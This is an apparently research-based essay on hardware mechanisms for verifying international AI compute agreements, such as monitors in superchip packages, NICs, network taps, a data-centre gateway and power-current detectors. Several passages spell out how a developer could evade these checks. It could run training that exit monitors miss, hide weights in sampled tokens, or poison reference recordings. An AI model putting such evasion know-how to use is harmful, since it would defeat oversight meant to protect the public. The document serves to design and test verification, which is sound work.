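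Nabeel and colleagues simulated 64 tiny Arm cores on a simple bus, a much simpler system than an AI accelerator. The arrangement might scale better than this suggests, because each monitor handles only one memory. An MI300A has 128 memory channels that share 5.3 TB/s, or 41 GB/s each. A monitor on one channel would see a 128-byte cache line about every 3 nanoseconds, while a relay on Grace Hopper's coherent link would see one every 0.28 nanoseconds. But a rule about access to an address is much simpler to check than a rule about training. These monitors could enforce boundaries and count traffic, and a guarantee processor would have to interpret the counts.

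A separate guarantee chiplet on a passive interposer would be easier to add, and its design could be published. Nabeel and colleagues rejected this arrangement because the security chiplet would be a bottleneck for all the traffic. The chiplet could avoid this by only receiving copies of the traffic or reading memory on request, but it would no longer be an interlock, and it would depend on other dies to send it everything.

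Circuits in an active interposer cannot monitor what happens inside a chiplet, which Nabeel and colleagues treat as out of scope. In Nvidia's superchips, most of the GPU's arithmetic and caching happens within its own dies, so the interposer would mainly show traffic to HBM and to other dies in the package. Nabeel and colleagues also assume that the machine's user is honest and that the chips may be untrustworthy. Under a treaty, however, the owner may attack the monitor, so the package would still need a secure enclosure.

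The accelerator's designer would have to plan the whole package around either part. In the MI300A, the dies under the processors already carry the traffic between the processors, so AMD would have to build the monitors into its own silicon or give up part of that silicon to another company. AMD (2024) describes a central "anchor" chiplet that handles security for all the others. It would be a natural place for guarantee logic, but AMD controls it.

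### Years to deploy

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they add another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI, which makes 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start work. If manufacturers started in December 2026, guarantee hardware would displace the older chips between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne's target for deployment was 2027.

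| Position | Who has to build it | How soon | Separate from the accelerator maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU control processors | Nvidia, as signed firmware | Relatively soon, with no estimate in years | No |
| Trusted environment on the CPU | The CPU maker, with software from anyone | Now on some x86 machines | No on Nvidia's superchips; the software can be independent |
| Logic under the HBM | Memory makers, with the accelerator's designer | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Partly, if the chiplet is open |
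| Guarantee chiplet or active interposer | An independent designer, with whoever designs and assembles the package | 3.7 to 7.9 years | A separate die in the maker's package |

The range covers integrated hardware in general, so applying it to the last two positions is an extrapolation. Guarantee logic in a standard HBM part might reach several accelerators at once and shorten the first stage. The second stage depends on how fast the world adds chips. Epoch AI found that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year. At that rate, the chips in use at the start would still provide about 10% of total computing power after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9, if nobody scrapped any. That might be too little to compete at the frontier but enough for a large secret project.

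The work is at an early stage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expected to release its first design profile for governance hardware in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow.

### Trusting the people who make the monitor

A monitor placed further inwards can observe more but depends on more of the manufacturer's work. A relay on the link would need the encryption keys from Nvidia, but it could be an open design, made in another factory, that inspectors could remove and examine. Guarantee logic in the GPU could observe far more, but inspectors would have to trust Nvidia about most of the circuits around it. Rival states would have the same reason to distrust it as they would a custom CPU.

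Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to build trust in a separate guarantee processor. Its designers could publish the design and let inspectors compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They could use FPGAs, whose regular structure makes alterations easier to spot. Or they could install three processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority's answer, although each additional supplier might also try to sabotage the accelerator. None of these measures would work well for control processors inside a proprietary GPU.

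Even a separate chip needs more than one kind of check. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known ways of verifying a chip from design through manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It recommends several layers of checks, carried out by neutral authorities, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips.

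Cankaya and colleagues list several attacks on chips during design and manufacturing. A supplier could hide a malicious function in a circuit design sold to the chip's maker. A factory could change the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which alters what they do while the layout still looks correct. Someone assembling the package could swap one die for another. An update can't repair any of these once the chips are in use.

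If someone had replaced the guarantee chiplet in 1,000 accelerators out of a million, the sampling formula gives a 96% probability that scanning 3,200 packages at random would find at least one of them, provided that the scan always recognises a false die. That assumption is reasonable for a crude substitution but poor for altered transistors. If the factory had made the same change to every chip, more scans with the same method would not help.

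A monitor inside the package would therefore also need evidence from outside the package. Petrie and Aarne recommend using several independent sources, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently. For example, if a GPU's control processor reported that the chip had been idle, a separate power meter could show that it had been running. Cankaya and colleagues avoid relying on any processor that both sides must trust. In their design, passive optical splitters let each side check what the other's equipment sends. The splitters need cables that both sides can reach, and a package has no such cables between its dies.

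## Could the monitor guard the exits of the whole superchip instead?

A guarantee processor could guard the superchip's exits if a secure enclosure surrounded the CPU and the accelerator together. It would check only the data leaving the enclosure, not the traffic on the coherent link. Existing network hardware can keep up with most of the connections out of the enclosure. The arrangement also suits AMD's MI300A, which has no link between CPU and GPU to interrupt.

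The drawback is that the accelerator's instructions no longer pass through the monitor. In the original flexHEG design, the CPU is outside the boundary, so every kernel has to cross that boundary. With the CPU inside, a program enters once as an ordinary file, and the driver turns it into machine instructions and launches them without sending anything out. A long training job on one superchip may therefore produce very little traffic at the exits.

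### How large should the sealed unit be?

Petrie and colleagues would put an AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor in one tamper-proof enclosure, or have several chips share the enclosure and the processor. Petrie and Aarne also consider sealing a tray, a rack or an entire data centre. For a superchip, the smallest practical unit to seal is the module.

The need for repairs limits how large a sealed unit can be. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's Llama 3 training run that one unexpected hardware failure occurs for every 50,000 hours of GPU use. The table applies that rate to three sealed units. The rate is only a rough guide here, because Meta's H100s were in conventional servers.

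| Sealed unit | GPUs | Average time between failures | What crosses the boundary, besides power and cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH200 module | 1 | 5.7 years | PCIe, NVLink, links to other CPUs, management |
| Grace Blackwell tray | 4 | 17 months | NVLink, network, management |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack | 72 | 29 days | Network, management |

A rack that somebody has to open every month gives an attacker regular opportunities. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the unit can keep working after a few failures. This is easier in an NVL72, where every GPU connects to every switch chip, than in the grids of Google's TPU accelerators, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others. A larger enclosure also has more surface to defend, and one successful breach exposes every GPU inside.

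Larger units have advantages too. An enclosure for a rack can follow the published dimensions of Nvidia's rack design and doesn't have to fit around each chip. NVLink traffic stays inside, so nobody has to encrypt or inspect it. Cooling is manageable, since NVL72 racks are already liquid-cooled. Petrie and Aarne describe a closed loop of coolant inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the boundary.

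### Monitoring at the NIC

Petrie and Aarne discuss several devices that could act as the monitor. On a Grace Blackwell machine, the speeds of these devices differ by a factor of several thousand.

| Device | Approximate speed each way | Must the traffic pass through it? |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-8 NIC | 100 GB/s | Yes, for data between racks |
| One NVLink switch chip | 3,600 GB/s | Yes, for its share of the data between GPUs |
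| Card in a drive slot | 16 GB/s, if the slot has four fifth-generation PCIe lanes | No |
| Management module | 1 GB/s | No |

They consider the NIC the most promising component for outside developers. It is already on the path between the server and the network, and the ConnectX-8 has programmable processors and encryption circuits that work at its full speed.

Amazon's Nitro cards are a precedent. They take over security-sensitive tasks from the server and keep customers' virtual machines apart. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that Amazon was also fitting its own NICs to its NVL72 systems, so a card from another company can replace Nvidia's.

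A monitoring NIC would need a buffer where the guarantee processor could read a small fraction of the passing data. It would also need DMA access to HBM and enough storage for months of logs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that studying existing NICs would take two to four person-years, and that designing an open-source guarantee block for future ones would take 10 to 40. Reprogramming an existing NIC would require its designer's help. Large cloud companies also have their own network management and encryption hardware, which would be costly to replace.

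Replacing only one kind of network card would leave some traffic unmonitored. In a GB200 tray, training data and saved weights would normally pass through the BlueField-3 cards instead of the ConnectX-7 NICs, so both kinds of card would need a monitor.

If every NIC had a monitor, the NICs could run the counting scheme described earlier, in which each interlock sends a table of operation counts ahead of its outgoing data. But a NIC has no count of the operations its own GPU has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting that number from performance counters, kernel code or power use. On a sealed superchip the kernels never pass through the NIC, so it would have to read them from memory or use performance counters or power use instead.

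Streaming complicates the count because the GPU can perform more operations while the NIC sends a long stream of data after the table, then add their results to the end of the stream. Petrie and Aarne propose including an allowance for these extra operations in the table and stopping the stream if the GPU exceeds it.

### NVLink switches

NVLink gives a sealed module or tray a much faster exit than its NICs do. Each NVLink switch chip connects to all 72 GPUs in the rack at 50 GB/s each way, so it can carry 3,600 GB/s in each direction, 36 times as much as a ConnectX-8 NIC.

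In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that tapping NVLink or its switches would be very difficult, because the technology is proprietary and runs at terabytes a second. In practice, Nvidia would have to build the monitor into its own switch chips.

Leaving these connections unmonitored is risky if the sealed unit is a tray. A developer could train one model across the rack while sending almost nothing through the NICs, or run an NVLink cable to undeclared GPUs. Sealing the whole rack would still hide a training run on its 72 GPUs, but the run couldn't grow beyond them without using the network.

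### Reading memory from a spare slot

A monitor could also sit off the data path. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVL72 trays have eight PCIe slots for drives, and operators may not use all of them. Nvidia lets devices from other companies read the GPU's HBM by DMA, so a guarantee processor on a card in a spare slot might be able to inspect that memory.

The card could support a simple audit. At random times it would copy the memory and store a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The developer would later hand over full copies that match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how the memory changed between copies. Copying the 186 GB in one GB200 GPU through a slot with four fifth-generation lanes would take about 12 seconds, so the job would have to pause, perhaps when it saves its weights anyway.

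Petrie and Aarne caution that a read passes through several components on its way to HBM, and that a sophisticated attacker may be able to make one of them return false data. On GB200, one of those components is the Grace CPU, which runs the owner's software. An enclosure would make the hardware harder to alter, but it wouldn't stop software or firmware from returning false data. GB300 may be better here because its NIC connects directly to the GPU, so a monitor at the NIC could avoid the CPU.

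The other caveat is that Nvidia's current confidential computing blocks DMA from third-party devices. Grace superchips probably don't support confidential computing, so this restriction matters more for x86 servers and perhaps for Vera Rubin. Petrie and Aarne think Nvidia may have to relax the restriction anyway so that confidential jobs can run efficiently across several servers.

### Using the server management module

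The baseboard management controller is another place where a monitor could go. In many data centres it is on a plug-in card that follows the DC-SCM standard. Nvidia's version for the NVL72 is slightly smaller than the standard but has the same electrical interfaces, so a dedicated flexHEG card would be relatively easy to install. The GPU's performance hardly depends on this card, which already has access to information such as power use.

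It may also be possible to let the card read HBM. The card's connection in a GB200 tray is a single third-generation PCIe lane, which carries about 1 GB/s, so copying all of one GPU's memory would take about three minutes. The card could check small samples much faster. But it is not on the main data path, and Petrie and Aarne warn that attackers could falsify its readings more easily.

Whoever designs the monitor has to secure this module in any case, because it can replace firmware.

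### A training run that the exits would miss

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10 billion weights on one GH200. Training usually takes 16 bytes per weight, and the optimizer state takes up 12 of them. *ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) divides those 12 bytes into 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, 4 for a running average of its gradients and 4 for a running average of the squared gradients.

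| Data | Bytes per weight | Total | Where it is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 20 GB | HBM |
| Gradients | 2 | 20 GB | HBM, then CPU memory |
| Optimizer state | 12 | 120 GB | CPU memory |

The total of 160 GB is too much for the 96 GB of HBM, but the module also has up to 480 GB of CPU memory. If the optimizer state stays there, each training step works like this:

1. The CPU copies the latest 16-bit weights to HBM, as *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) describes. This sends 20 GB over NVLink-C2C.
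2. The GPU processes a batch of text and calculates the gradients. It sends them to the CPU as they become ready, which is another 20 GB in the other direction.
3. The CPU uses the gradients to update the optimizer state and produce new weights.

None of this data passes through the NIC. Lian and colleagues' *SuperOffload* method sends 32-bit numbers and would move twice as much data, also entirely inside the module.

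To compare this with the traffic at the exits, suppose each step processes 500,000 tokens of four bytes each. Training needs about six operations per weight per token, or 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per step. At 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of the GPU's peak, a step takes 75 seconds. In that time, 2 MB of text enters the module and 40 GB crosses the coherent link, 20,000 times as much.

A full run on 200 billion tokens would take 400,000 steps, or about a year. The exits would carry 800 GB of text in and 20 GB of finished weights out, while 16 million GB crossed the link between the chips. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a smaller amount of data, would take less than two days with a billion tokens. The module would receive 20 GB of weights and 4 GB of text, and send out 20 GB of new weights.

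A machine that only answers users also loads weights and receives text. The main difference in this example is the 20 GB of weights that leaves at the end, which takes 0.2 seconds on a ConnectX-8. The weights could also leave through a one-gigabit-per-second management port in less than three minutes, so a monitor on the NICs alone could miss them. Or the developer might keep the weights on the same superchip and use the new model to answer users, in which case only text would leave.

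Offloading is older than superchips. Ren and colleagues used it to train a 10-billion-weight model on a single Nvidia V100, a GPU with a separate host CPU. In that kind of server, all the gradients and updated weights cross the host link, so an interlock at the GPU's PCIe port might be able to recognise them. An interlock at the exits of a whole superchip would not have that chance, because the traffic between the CPU and GPU stays inside the superchip.

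### How much the blind spot matters

The same traffic appears at the exits when a job is too large for one sealed unit. *ZeRO* (2019), which describes how to divide training among many GPUs, calculates how much data they exchange. If the GPUs divide the gradients and optimizer state among themselves, each one communicates two numbers per weight in every step, the gradient and the updated weight. If they also divide the weights, each communicates three. For the 10-billion-weight model at two bytes per number, that is 40 GB per GPU per step in the first case and 60 GB in the second.

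Exit monitors are therefore better at detecting large training runs than small ones. An auditor with no information from inside a sealed GPU can assume that it always worked at its peak rate. A GH200 that performs 990 trillion operations a second would complete about 3 × 10²² in a year. It would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, a limit that Petrie and Aarne use as an example. A sealed rack of 72 GPUs, each about two and a half times as fast, would need about 18 years.

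An agreement with a limit that high could leave activity inside one module or rack unmonitored, as long as monitoring at the exits showed that the sealed units were not working together. This would not be enough if the agreement also restricted fine-tuning, because fine-tuning may need only a few days on one superchip.

Memory is a weak constraint. The GPUs in a GB200 rack have 13.4 TB of HBM, enough to hold the training state for more than 800 billion weights at 16 bytes per weight, not counting intermediate results.

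### Limiting what can leave

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting the bandwidth of the exits without inspecting the traffic. In its example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry answers to users but not the gradients that a larger training run would have to exchange.

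If 128 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the rate Cankaya and colleagues assume for a busy data centre, their answers need about 1 MB/s at four bytes per token. Sending the example's 20 GB of gradients at that speed would take more than five hours for every step.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that real services add about 200 bytes of formatting to each token they send to a user. A limit that allowed for this formatting would have to be about 50 MB/s, and sending the same gradients would then take less than seven minutes. Removing the formatting at the boundary would allow a much tighter limit.

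This method works on encrypted traffic, because the device only has to limit the data rate. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring, but no access to the developer's code. An NVL72 rack, with 72 GPUs and fast connections between them, would be a natural group to put behind one limit. However, they warn that better methods for training across distant data centres would weaken the approach, since they need less communication. A bandwidth limit also doesn't restrict a training run that stays inside the group.

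### Network taps around a cluster

Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent ways to verify an agreement: security features in the chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The network taps would record random samples of the data passing between parts of a cluster. Each tap between servers or racks would have to handle about 100 GB/s, enough to fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a small part of the data.

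An inspector would then use the samples to check the developer's account of what the cluster was doing. The sketch by Baker and colleagues has three main parts:

1. The taps record data that enters and leaves the accelerators, including kernels.
2. Secure computers that both sides have checked run some of the kernels again, to confirm that their instructions do what the developer says.
3. Software compares the recorded data with the declared program and looks for other work. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem.

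Superchips interfere with the start of this process because the CPU sends kernels to the GPU inside the sealed module, tray or rack, so a tap around it never receives them. The tap can record program files that arrive over the network, but this doesn't prove that the GPU ran them. Baker and colleagues expect that taps further from the chips may be more useful as a supplement to another method, in which inspectors repeat random parts of a declared job and check whether the results match.

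They also suggest testing for hidden data with a tap that can send data as well as record it. The tap would fill most of the cluster's memory with known values and then request them back. If the values came back correctly, little memory would be left for anything else. On a superchip, the test would have to fill the CPU's memory too, because the example above keeps its optimizer state there. For a GH200 with 576 GB in total, this takes about six seconds at 100 GB/s, compared with one second for the HBM alone. Any drives inside the enclosure would need a separate test.

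Encryption would make the samples unreadable unless the developer shared the keys, perhaps only with secure computers that it supervises. Close monitoring would also require a tap or sensor for every AI chip, which would mean producing and installing millions of devices. Using fewer devices, such as one per rack, would increase the margin of error.

### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

The outermost exit is the data centre's connection to the outside world. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for it that fingerprints everything passing through. The gateway treats the whole building as a black box, so its design is the same for superchips and conventional servers.

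An answer to a user would leave the data centre like this:

1. The gateway receives the answer before the data centre encrypts it for the internet.
2. It replaces parts of the packet headers that could hide a message, such as port numbers, with random values. The developer and the auditor each contribute to these values, so neither can choose them.
3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a message either.
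4. It calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the auditor. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of this signal, to confirm that the auditor receives nothing more.
5. The developer stores the full data. If the auditor later challenges a hash, the developer sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation and compares the result.

The gateway is meant to stop a developer from taking the results of secret work out of the building. It does not detect the work itself. If the developer kept the 10-billion-weight model inside and used it there, the gateway might never carry anything unusual.

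Some information could also get out inside ordinary answers. Language models choose partly at random between possible next words, and small rounding differences mean that repeating the computation may not give exactly the same result. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room to hide about 0.1 bits per token. In a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, all answering users at full speed, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out 1 TB in less than three days, or the 20 GB of weights from the example in a little over an hour.

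This worst case assumes that the developer controls every answer. Software that always produces exactly the same output for the same input would reduce it. The design also does not restrict hidden messages in incoming data, such as users' prompts.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the hardware. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their approach assumes that data cannot leave the building by any other route, such as radio or the power lines. Those routes would require separate physical monitoring.

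### Checking the power supply

Power cables are exits too, and an outside meter on them could expose a false report that a GPU was idle.

Converting power into a number of operations is much harder. Baker and colleagues note that software may use anywhere from less than 1% to around 90% of an AI chip's peak rate, and that the relationship between this share and power is complex. Measuring the power of CPUs and AI chips together adds error, because the auditor has to estimate the CPUs' share and subtract it.

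Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a GPU's supply current can at least show that the GPU is doing something other than its declared work. The November study used one Nvidia H200 NVL, which is a GPU on a PCIe card with a separate host CPU, not a superchip. A coil around the card's auxiliary power cable measured the current about 200,000 times a second during 62 runs totalling 23.4 hours. All the AI jobs used a small model with 168 million weights.

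The detector learned only from recordings of permitted activity (reading prompts, generating text and idling). It flagged five-second windows in which the current looked different from those recordings. Kimpson tried to disguise training in five ways, including alternating it with text generation, running both at once, varying the timing of the steps and lowering the GPU's power limit. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training.

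Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five overlapping windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of text generation, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. Only about half an hour of that time was text generation and the rest was idling, so the false-alarm rate on a busy machine is uncertain.

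These results depend on good reference recordings. One set trains the detector to recognize permitted activity, and another determines the alarm threshold. Kimpson changed the two sets to see how the monitor would fail.

| Recordings for learning | Recordings for the threshold | Hidden training | Permitted activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, text generation, idling | Text generation, idling | All 188 episodes caught | One false alarm |
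| Text generation | Text generation | An alarm was already on when 164 of the 188 episodes began | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Text generation | Text generation, idling | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

In the last case, idling registered as unusual, so the threshold rose until even training fell below it, and an auditor would have received no warning. An operator could cause this kind of failure deliberately by training during the reference recordings. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted activity completely hid one of the disguised runs. Kimpson recommends that auditors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known training that closely resembles permitted work.

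An alarm doesn't prove that anyone trained a model, because undeclared work unrelated to AI also kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The operators in the study did not adapt to the detector. Kimpson also did not test diluted low-rank adaptation, a disguised form of fine-tuning that needs little compute and was the hardest to detect in earlier studies.

It is unclear how well the method would work on a superchip. A coil on the module's main supply would pick up the CPU as well as the GPU, so the reference recordings would probably have to cover everything the CPU is allowed to do. In the offloading example, the CPU's updates might add a recognisable pattern, or other programs on the CPU might obscure the GPU's pattern. A coil on the GPU's own supply would avoid some of this confusion but would have to go inside the module.

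Power records can also be used to limit how much computation could be hidden, without identifying it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) derive a conservative upper limit. Kimpson reports that this limit becomes much tighter if the auditor can rerun and measure the declared work. The gateway's hashes could help because they would stop the developer from changing its account of the data centre's inputs and outputs before the auditor reruns the work.
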